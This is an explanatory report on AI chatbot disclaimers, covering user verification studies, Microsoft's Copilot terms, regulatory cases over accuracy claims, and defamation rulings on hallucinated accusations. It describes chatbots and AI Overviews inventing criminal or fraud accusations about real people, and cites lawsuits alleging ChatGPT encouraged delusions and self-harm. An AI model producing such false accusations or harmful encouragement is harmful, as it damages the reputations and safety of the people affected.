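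In surveys, trust in AI is limited. Only 11% of the respondents found AI results very trustworthy. Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 46% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results said they did not trust them. Use has kept growing, however. In Ipsos polling cited by Kelley and colleagues, the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% the following April.

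Many people evidently use AI without trusting it much, so a poll that finds widespread distrust doesn't prove that users are careful. It also doesn't prove that warnings caused the distrust, because distrustful respondents often mentioned mistakes they had caught themselves, such as references that did not exist.

### What people do in recorded conversations

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of people exaggerating how careful they are. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from two collections of conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to give to researchers. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies by whether they accepted the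 answer, asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), or disputed it. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases.

The survey's 75% is a share of people, while the figure from the logs is a share of replies, so the gap between them does not by itself show that people check far less than they say. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that they check sometimes. If three quarters of users questioned 38% of the answers they got and the rest questioned none, the overall rate would be slightly under 29%.

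The two figures also cover different behaviour. The logs don't show what users did outside the conversation, so someone who confirmed the answer with a search engine and then carried on counts as accepting it. Someone who asked the chatbot whether it was sure counts as checking, even though they consulted no other source. Users who left to look something up and never came back are missing from the data, because an exchange counts only if the user replies. People who share their conversations may also be atypical. The true rate of verification could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

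One person reviewed 200 replies that the model labelled as checking and 200 that it labelled as disputing, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many checking or disputing replies the model missed.

Scepticism also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least about 71% of the answers. Sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than help with writing, so the task may prompt much of the checking. Users also had little to check against. Answers referred to research, reports or experts in about 32% of the exchanges and contained a web address in about 1%, although the records may be missing some links that users saw on screen.

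Biswas and Lin found that users scrutinised answers more often when they contained a disclaimer. After adjustment for topic, length, model and other differences, the ratio of requests for evidence to acceptances was 1.47 times as high after answers with a disclaimer as after those without one. The ratio of disputes to acceptances was 1.67 times as high.

The disclaimers in the study are caveats within answers, so this result does not show that the line beneath the chat box works. That line was not part of the recorded text, and because it appears under every answer, there are no answers without it for comparison. Even for caveats within answers, the cause is uncertain, because models may add them to difficult or risky answers that users might have doubted anyway. Refusals were even more strongly associated with both kinds of reply, most likely because users argue with a chatbot that won't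 help them.

An attempt to test medical caveats more directly was inconclusive. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, seven of which included a caveat such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose". The caveats had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. But the caveats varied in wording, the advice also varied in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw all the exchanges in an order that was not randomized, so the effect of the caveats cannot be isolated. Accuracy had a much clearer effect. People trusted inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, although 36% still accepted wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

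### The missing experiment

None of these studies followed real chatbot users for weeks, with and without a general warning, and recorded whether they checked the answers. Such an experiment would assign users to groups at random and include both newcomers and people who have seen the warning thousands of times. It would record whether users opened links or searched elsewhere, whether they found the error, and what they decided. It would measure trust separately, so that a change in attitude was not mistaken for a change in behaviour. Some of the questions would need known answers, because checking more is useful only if it catches mistakes.

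The experiment would have to be large because even a small effect could justify a line of text that costs almost nothing to display. Suppose a warning raises the share of answers that people check from 10% to 11%. Over a million answers, that is 10,000 extra checks. Using the earlier figures for a quick search, these checks would cost $20,000 and catch about 720 errors, so the warning would be worth having if those errors would otherwise have cost users more than about $28 each on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need nearly 15,000 people in each group if they observed one answer per person, whereas the trial with medical students had 186 people in total.

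OpenAI or Google could easily find that many participants among its own users, and would not have to leave anyone unwarned. Either company could compare the permanent warning with one that disappears for a few weeks at a time, which would also test whether users notice the warning again after a break.

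## How warnings sit beside advertising, and what regulators require

Participants in the experiments read a warning on its own or with an answer. Real customers have often seen advertisements for the product first, and these may make it sound much more reliable than the warning does. Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot became the best-known example of a warning that did not match the advertising.

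### "For entertainment purposes only"

In April 2026, people on social media began sharing a passage from the Copilot terms that took effect on October 24, 2025. In it, Microsoft said that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that users should not rely on it for important advice. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* notes that some users compared the wording to the small print used by psychics and ghost hunters. Many were already annoyed at how heavily Microsoft was building Copilot into Windows.

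A Microsoft spokesperson told the magazine PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing. The spokesperson said it no longer reflected how people used Copilot and that Microsoft would change it in the next update.

The phrase does go back to Bing. The earliest text in Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* describes the chatbot as "for entertainment purposes" and tells people not to use it "for advice of any kind". But Microsoft kept the sentence after it renamed the chatbot Copilot, and one later version applied the same terms to consumers' Copilot features in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com, which few people use for entertainment.

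In October 2025, Microsoft rewrote the terms to make them "clearer and simpler". It added the word "only" to the entertainment clause and narrowed the warning from advice of any kind to "important advice". Microsoft had evidently looked at the passage and chosen to keep a version of it.

The clause also fits badly with the rest of the document, which tells users to check Copilot's information before making decisions. The terms also cover shopping through Copilot and "Actions", tasks that Copilot carries out on a user's behalf and for which the user is "solely responsible". Users agree to indemnify Microsoft (cover its losses and legal fees) for claims arising from their use of Copilot. Microsoft would have little need for these provisions if people used Copilot only for entertainment.

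Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* points out that the entertainment clause applied only to individuals. Companies that bought Copilot for their staff had different terms, since the consumer terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, unless a particular app adopts them. Office Watch still calls the gap between the terms and the marketing a "huge contradiction". This criticism is fair for households that Microsoft encouraged to use Copilot for letters and budgets, but less so for companies that never agreed to the clause.

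Microsoft's terms for business customers, *For Online Services*, contain narrower warnings. Microsoft states that it did not design the services for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical or environmental damage. A customer that uses them this way must cover Microsoft's costs if somebody sues, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. Microsoft also makes customers responsible for any AI agents they build and for showing their own users suitable medical disclaimers. It promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over Copilot's output, but that promise does not cover factual errors.

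Since then, the boundary between the two versions has become harder to see. Microsoft began merging its consumer and business Copilot apps in August 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*). Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) warns that with both accounts in one app, people could easily paste company material into a personal chat. They could just as easily lose track of which contract applies. For example, an accountant might use the same app to ask about a client's tax return under a work account and about their own under a personal one.

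Microsoft also updated its main consumer contract, the Microsoft Services Agreement, on September 30, 2026. Its summary of the changes lists a renamed Copilot section and a clarification of which versions the agreement covers (Microsoft, 2026). The summary doesn't mention the entertainment clause, which was in the separate Copilot terms, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft kept its promise to change the wording.

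In the updated agreement, Microsoft does treat Copilot as something people use for serious purposes. According to ConductAtlas, the agreement bars consumers from using Microsoft's AI services for decisions that significantly affect someone's finances, job or legal position "without appropriate human oversight". It also caps what a user can recover at one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. Someone who paid $20 a month and lost $400 because of a wrong answer could recover at most $20, if the cap is enforceable.

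Microsoft pays closer attention to its business terms. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records revisions to the section on responsible use of AI in May, July, August and November 2026. The company could presumably have corrected one sentence in its consumer terms before that sentence went viral.

### What users, buyers and investors hear

Microsoft describes Copilot differently depending on whether it is limiting its responsibility, selling the product or reporting on its business.

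| Audience | Promise | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | "Your personal AI companion" | For entertainment only; not for important advice (October 2025 terms) |
| Business buyers | "More capable, reliable agents" | Not designed for uses where a failure could seriously hurt someone |
| Investors | Accuracy better than competitors' | Flawed AI could harm people and expose Microsoft to liability |

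Microsoft (2026) made the promise to business buyers in an October 2026 announcement about Copilot Studio, its software for building agents. A month earlier, *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) had described the relaunched Copilot as the core of Microsoft's long-term AI strategy. In its technical documentation, Microsoft tells buyers that it takes steps to reduce hallucinations and provides "responsible use disclaimers".

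On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said Copilot's daily users had grown "nearly 3x year-over-year", Windows Central reported. Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'* contrasts Copilot's consumer terms with Nadella's claim on the same call that Microsoft 365 Copilot's accuracy was unmatched. In its 2025 annual report, however, Microsoft warns shareholders that AI systems may produce harmful content, which could damage the company's reputation or lead to lawsuits.

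Most of these statements are compatible. A product can be more accurate than its rivals and still make mistakes, and Nadella was talking about the workplace version, which the entertainment clause did not cover. Only that clause is hard to reconcile with the rest, because it rules out any serious purpose for the product.

The cautions also have different aims. Consumer terms limit what Microsoft owes a user, while risk factors in an annual report warn shareholders about what errors could cost the company. American securities law gives companies a reason to be specific in the second case. It protects some forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have refused to accept boilerplate. A company that told investors only that its forecasts might contain mistakes would get little protection. (This statutory protection excludes initial public offerings,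 such as the one for which Anthropic filed in October 2026, but courts apply a similar rule of their own to those.)

OpenAI and Anthropic also combine strong promises with cautions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. In *Introducing GPT-5*, the company called the model its best yet for health questions but added that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about test results. OpenAI says it developed the product with more than 260 physicians and does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

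That caution is more useful than "ChatGPT can make mistakes", because OpenAI put it in the announcement itself and it names uses to avoid. Yet someone who uploads a blood test and asks what a high reading means wants something very close to a diagnosis. The product encourages such questions, and the user has to work out when an explanation becomes a diagnosis.

When Anthropic launched Claude for financial firms in July 2025, it said an Excel agent built on Claude Opus 4 had scored 83% on complex spreadsheet tasks. A bank can infer that the agent failed about one task in six on that test and plan its checking accordingly. In its consumer terms, Anthropic tells individuals to confirm all of Claude's output but gives no such figure.

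### When a disclaimer fails to correct an advertisement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

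The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, often called the *net impression*. Under the 1983 statement, accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The FTC's later guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), adds that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot contradict it. For example, an advertiser can qualify "free delivery" by printing "on orders over $50" clearly beside it, but the claim is false if the terms of use add a delivery fee.

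A federal appeals court applied the principle strictly in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006). The defendants had mailed small businesses and individuals cheques for about $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. The company billed roughly 225,000 customers, fewer than 1% of whom ever used the service. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was true.

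European Union law is similar. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the overall presentation of a product can mislead the average consumer even if every statement in it is correct. Companies can also break the directive by leaving out important information or providing it unclearly or too late.

A general warning can help an advertisement comply with these rules. If a developer advertises a chatbot as a helpful way to start researching a holiday, a visible notice that it makes mistakes supplies the information the advertisement left out. But the notice gives no error rate, so it cannot correct an inflated accuracy figure. If a company advertised 98% accuracy when the true figure was 53%, it would have to state the true figure to correct the claim, and removing the claim would be simpler.

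Where the company puts the warning also matters. Customers see a line beneath the chat box after they have signed up and perhaps paid. A warning in the terms of use, which few customers read, does little to change the impression the advertisement makes.

### Praise and measurable claims

Advertisers may exaggerate in ways that nobody would treat as fact. American lawyers call this *puffery*, and the European directive also allows exaggerated statements that people are not meant to take literally. "Our smartest model yet" is probably puffery, because smartness has no agreed measure. But a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it runs the advertisement.

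OpenAI made a factual claim when it announced that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. According to OpenAI's technical report, 11.6% of GPT-5's answers had at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Customers need the error rate itself to judge how much checking to do, because another company could advertise the same 45% improvement after cutting its rate from 2% to 1.1%. The 11.6% rate applies only to the mix of questions that OpenAI tested.

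"Reliable" is harder to classify. On its own, Microsoft's phrase "more capable, reliable agents" is too vague to test. But if Microsoft put it beside a chart of completed tasks, customers would reasonably read it as a summary of the chart.

In 2000, an American appeals court found a similar shift in Papa John's use of the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan was harmless opinion by itself but became a misleading factual claim once the company used it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough to Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost its lawsuit because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

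This discourages developers from publishing error rates, even though customers would be better off with them. A company that publishes an error rate can get into legal trouble if the number is wrong, while one that says only "reliable" is fairly safe. Regulators can reduce the problem by accepting honest figures that turn out to be somewhat off, as long as the company tested its product properly and explained how.

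### Accuracy claims that lacked evidence

DoNotPay, an American company, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It said customers could use the service to sue people and produce valid legal documents without a human lawyer. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to assess it.

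DoNotPay settled with the FTC, which finalized the order in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not claim that its product performs like a lawyer without evidence. The order doesn't stop the company from selling legal help from an imperfect chatbot, as long as it describes the product accurately.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its case against the company, the FTC said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, because the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned mainly for academic writing.

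The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025. It requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, keep that evidence, email affected customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. Workado did not have to pay anything. Workado and DoNotPay both settled, so no court has tested the FTC's allegations against either company.

Texas reached the first well-known settlement over a stated hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one per 100,000. In September 2024, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that an investigation had found that these figures were probably inaccurate.

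A rate that low is very hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to examine almost 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was under one in 100,000. They would also need to define "severe", since getting a patient's age wrong by a year is probably harmless but leaving out an allergy could be fatal.

Pieces denied doing anything wrong and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Many researchers want users to be told how often and where a product fails, and these terms come close to that. However, the information goes to hospitals, not to the patients described in the summaries.

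In all three cases, the company had made a specific promise: work as good as a lawyer's, 98% accuracy, or a severe error rate below one in 100,000. None of the cases shows that a regulator would act against a developer that sells a capable assistant in general terms and admits that it makes mistakes. Federal policy has also become friendlier to AI companies. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation. That order did not concern accuracy claims, so its cancellation does not undermine the reasoning in the DoNotPay and Workado cases.

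### Unclear limits and unclear warnings

In June 2025, the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews American advertisements, published a decision on Microsoft's marketing of Copilot. Microsoft had advertised that 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive, depending on how many weeks they had used Copilot. The Division found that the study behind these figures showed what users thought about their productivity, not how much they got done. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

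The Division also examined Business Chat, a feature that Microsoft said worked seamlessly across all of a customer's data. Business Chat could not do everything that Copilot did inside individual apps, and some tasks required extra manual steps. Because Microsoft called all of these products Copilot, customers might not realise that they differed. The Division recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the limits, though it found support for several of the company's other claims.

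Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations. The Division has no legal power to enforce them, but it can refer an uncooperative advertiser to the FTC. The decision did not address hallucinations, but its point about the shared name also applies to the later confusion over the entertainment clause, which many people assumed covered every Copilot.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has dealt most directly with general warnings. In June 2025, it opened an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that its models could hallucinate. The authority treated the risk of false answers as information consumers need when deciding whether to use a chatbot.

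The authority closed the case around the start of 2026 without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek had offered to make its warnings about hallucinations more prominent and easier to understand, and the authority made these commitments binding. If DeepSeek breaks them, the authority can fine it up to €10 million.

The Italian case suggests that a developer operating in Europe needs a clear warning about hallucinations. It doesn't show that such a warning is enough, because the authority accepted a settlement and set no general standard. A better notice also may not help users much, since general warnings had little effect in most of the experiments. The authority could have learned more by having DeepSeek measure whether users checked answers more often after the change.

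### The states' suits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

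These suits are at an early stage, and the states' claims are unproven. The suits go beyond the earlier cases because safety has no single measure comparable to Workado's 98%. OpenAI could argue that a general assurance of safety is too vague to be a factual claim, or that it was true given the protections it had built. The states could answer that the assurance is material because a parent would take it seriously when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

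OpenAI's general warning seems unlikely to help it much here. A parent who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" will probably think of a wrong date in a history essay, not of a chatbot that encourages a child's delusions. To correct a false impression of safety, the warning would have to mention that kind of danger. Private lawsuits over such injuries also raise the question of whether ChatGPT caused them. A state that sues over deceptive marketing can focus more on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true.

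### What the EU's AI Act requires

The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act are mostly about whether something comes from AI, not whether it is right. Under Article 50, developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

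Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require developers to disclose a chatbot's error rate or warn that it makes errors. A chatbot labelled as an AI could comply even if all its answers were wrong. Google's line "AI responses may include mistakes" goes further than Article 50 in that it mentions reliability as well as AI.

The Act does require information about accuracy for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions go to the deployer, such as an employer, not to the applicant the software rejects. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,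 2026).

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have a separate duty to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them. For example, a start-up that builds a tax assistant on such a model is entitled to this information, but the assistant's users are not and depend on the start-up to pass it on.

Whether a general chatbot is high-risk under the Act depends on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines by reference to the developer's instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A chatbot does not become high-risk just because somebody asks it to compare two CVs. But a developer that advertised its chatbot for choosing job candidates would have trouble avoiding the accuracy duties by saying in its terms that nobody should use it for hiring.

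## Claims by people and firms about whom a model said something false

Regulators act against companies that mislead their customers. A person falsely described as a criminal in a model's output may never have been a customer, and usually has to sue for defamation.

In the United States, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement did harm, although the law presumes harm in some cases. For a private person, fault usually means negligence. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was.

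A developer's warning can affect two elements of these claims: whether a reasonable reader takes the output as fact, and whether the developer took care. It doesn't affect the others, such as whether the accusation is false or whether it drove customers away.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI in Georgia, is a media spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received the false answer, sat on its board. He had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the foundation. According to Inforrm, a British blog on media law, several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced the false accusation of embezzlement.

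Riehl had good reasons to doubt the accusation. He had seen the warnings and earlier fabrications, and he knew that the data behind his version of ChatGPT predated the lawsuit. According to Goldman, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up.

On May 19, 2025, the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. She gave three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

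One reason for the ruling was that the output did not state a fact about Walters. The judge reasoned that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position", who knew that ChatGPT invents things and had been warned repeatedly, would not have taken the accusation as fact "without attempting to verify it".

The judge also found that Walters had not shown fault. To prove negligence, he needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, and he had none. She held that he was a public figure, since by his own account his programme draws 1.2 million people for each 15-minute segment. She also held that he had not proved actual malice. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to avoid such errors industry-leading. The judge counted the warnings among those efforts, so they helped OpenAI on fault as well as the meaning of the output.

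Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted in his deposition that the accusation had not harmed him, and the judge refused to presume harm after that admission. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The ruling on meaning is the most important of the three for developers, and the easiest to question. A reader who wants to verify a statement usually takes it as a claim of fact that might be wrong. If a tabloid reports that police have arrested a well-known actor, a sceptical reader may look for a second source, but the tabloid has still stated a fact. Walters's lawyers made a similar point with their comparison to a neighbourhood gossip. The comparison works well where listeners believe the gossip anyway, but it did little for Walters because the only person who received the story did not believe it, and the story did not harm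 Walters.

### How little the Georgia case decides

Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued, and that such a weak case offers only limited guidance on when developers are liable. The court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, and OpenAI would have won without the warnings because Walters had no damages. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other courts are free to disagree with it.

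Even in deciding what the output meant, the judge relied on the warnings together with Riehl's past experience and his knowledge of the cutoff date. Goldman infers that a developer may have a better defence when the user knows that models hallucinate. The same reasoning may not apply to someone trying ChatGPT for the first time who has seen only the warning beneath the chat box.

Goldman also questions how the judge assessed care. The judge compared OpenAI with industry standards, but OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them. It will probably always meet them, while a smaller developer may not. Disputes over what the industry standard is, or whether a company should have adopted a newer safeguard, could also make such lawsuits expensive. And the judge implied that a developer that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice. If other courts agree, public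 figures will find it very hard to win.

Inforrm expects the argument that disclaimers change how readers understand a model's answers to weaken as models become more accurate. People will be more likely to take the answers as fact, whatever the disclaimers say. More accurate models should make fewer false accusations, but the warnings may give developers less protection against claims over the ones they still make.

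Walters would probably also have lost in England and Wales, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show serious harm to their reputation. That is difficult when the only reader disbelieved the statement. An English court could dismiss such a claim on this ground without deciding what legal effect a disclaimer has.

### The Munich ruling against Google

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, a search for the name of the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* translates its opening as "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam".

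The Overviews described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never happened, and told readers how to respond. They also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source Google listed was a law firm's article that warned about someone else and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on February 24.

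Google's main defence was that it ran a search engine and only displayed what other people had written. This distinction matters in German law. German courts can order even someone who is not at fault to stop interfering with another person's rights, but they treat a search engine that merely lists other people's pages as an indirect participant, which has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation.

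The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held on May 28, 2026, that the AI Overviews were Google's own statements. Google's AI had answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under headings that no source used, and added advice. More importantly, it had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court attributed these claims to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

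The court then explained why the older rulings on search engines did not help. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had ruled that search engines have no general duty to check pages, because the internet would be unusable without search engines and because they have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges pointed out that ordinary links already make the web usable without an Overview. Google can also check an Overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with its source pages. Oumi's software makes that kind of comparison, so the check is technically possible, though doing it for every search would cost far more.

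### Why the chance to check did not excuse Google

The court accepted that users might know to check AI answers, as Google argued, but held that authors do not ordinarily escape liability for a statement just because further research could disprove it.

The court compared the Overview to the front page of a newspaper. German courts recognise that many people read only the headline, so a publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, as long as the headline makes sense on its own. Courts apply the same rule to the short teasers on news sites and apps. An Overview also makes sense on its own, and the judges saw no reason why users would normally check it. Like Google's critics, they thought the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

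The judges also observed that the Overview contained no indication that its content might be unreliable. This leaves some doubt about what the case decides on warnings. The judgment mentions the label "Overview with AI" and a three-dot menu that opens a box with further explanation, but it does not discuss a visible notice that the answer might contain mistakes. In its first report on the ruling, PPC Land wrote that Google had relied on the AI label as a warning and that the court had rejected the argument, but the argument in the judgment is about links and what users generally know.

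The court asks how a sensible and unprejudiced audience would understand the words in the context it can see, so a clear notice inside the Overview might have made some difference. But a general warning would not have answered the court's other objections. A reader told that "AI responses may include mistakes" still reads that the publisher is known for scams and still has to research whether that is true. The court said that leaving this research to the reader does not excuse the author.

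Correcting the specific mistake would have been more useful. Some later Overviews included a note not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google argued that an order was no longer needed because it had changed its system. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared, and the algorithms could produce them again.

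### The gap that the court wanted to close

The court also declined to extend the search-engine rules to Overviews because doing so could have left nobody liable for the false accusation. The publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, because those pages did not contain the accusation. If Google had to remove only obviously unlawful claims, the publishers also could not have made it act if showing that the accusation was false took a careful investigation.

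The argument is persuasive against limiting liability to obvious violations. It is weaker as a reason to hold Google liable before anybody complains, since a victim who can force a correction by writing to Google has a partial remedy. The court left open whether Google could be liable without a complaint, because the publishers had complained through two channels. What developers must do in practice depends largely on the answer. They would need staff and a working form to investigate complaints, but to prevent every false accusation they would have to check answers before anyone reads them.

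The court granted only part of what the publishers asked for. It refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt-collection company, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. It also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might have drawn from the Overviews but that appeared in neither.

Google had to show that the more damaging factual claims were true. It submitted complaints from customer-review sites, but the court found them insufficient because nobody had verified them. The court classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But this opinion rested on a nonexistent connection to other companies. The court also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an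 algorithm rather than from anyone's conviction.

The Munich ruling against Google is an interim injunction from a first-instance court. When Google announced that it planned to appeal, its spokesperson told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (quoted in So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision had appeared by early December 2026. German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice from an interim injunction, so that court could consider the publishers' claim only if one side brought full proceedings.

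### How far the two rulings conflict

| | Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Publishers v. Google, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One journalist who had seen the warnings and did not believe the output | Anyone who searched for the publisher and a word that Google suggested |
| Remedy | Claimed damages and got none | Order not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach |
| Need for fault | Negligence, and actual malice because Walters was a public figure | None |
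| Complaint before the lawsuit | No request for a retraction | Letter and online form, after which a similar text appeared |
| Role of the warning | Helped to show that the output did not state a fact and that OpenAI took care | The court saw no sign of unreliability in the text and held that the chance to check was no excuse |

Much of the difference comes from what the claimants wanted. Walters sought money for a past statement, while the publishers sought an order against future ones. German law generally requires fault before a court can award damages, so the publishers would have had to prove more if they had asked for compensation. American courts rarely order anyone to stop making a statement before a trial establishes that it is false.

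If the publishers had sued in Georgia, they would have had stronger evidence of fault than Walters had, because Google displayed a similar text after receiving their complaint. The people who read the text would also have had no special knowledge of how Google's AI works. If Walters had complained to OpenAI and then sued in Munich, he might have obtained an order barring ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but no money. He would still have had to address the fact that the only person who read the accusation knew better than to believe it.

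The courts disagree about how verification affects liability. The Georgia judge reasoned that an answer is not a statement of fact to a reader who would check it before believing it. The Munich court was willing to assume that users know they should check, but still held Google responsible. An American court that applied the Georgia reasoning to an Overview could therefore reach the opposite result from Munich on the same words. The Georgia judge did not have to extend that reasoning to ordinary readers, because Riehl was not one.

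### Other German cases

The Munich ruling has already influenced another court. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the case of a German doctor who was a chief physician at a university hospital until June 2026. On August 28, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode had generated when someone searched for his name and the German word for a suspension from work. According to the answer, he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. The allegations apparently concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital, and the newspaper articles that Google linked did not contain the doctor's name.

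The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google told him that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter in September did not help. On September 24, the regional court in Aachen ordered Google not to repeat three versions of the text. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court followed the Munich court in holding Google responsible for what AI Mode produces, and noted that Google could have discovered the error by asking its own AI about the doctor's objections. Pfitzer mentions no finding on a warning about mistakes. This order, too, is interim and concerned a company that had refused to act on a complaint.

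An earlier case involved SpaceXSI's chatbot Grok, whose account on the social network X falsely posted that taxpayers fund Campact, a German campaigning association. Campact does not even have the tax-privileged status of a German charity, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* notes. LG Hamburg (2025) issued an interim order against the company, then called xAI, on September 23, 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the court had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. The court did not rely on the fact that people in Germany can use X and Grok. Unlike a private reply from ChatGPT, a post on X can reach many readers who never asked Grok anything.

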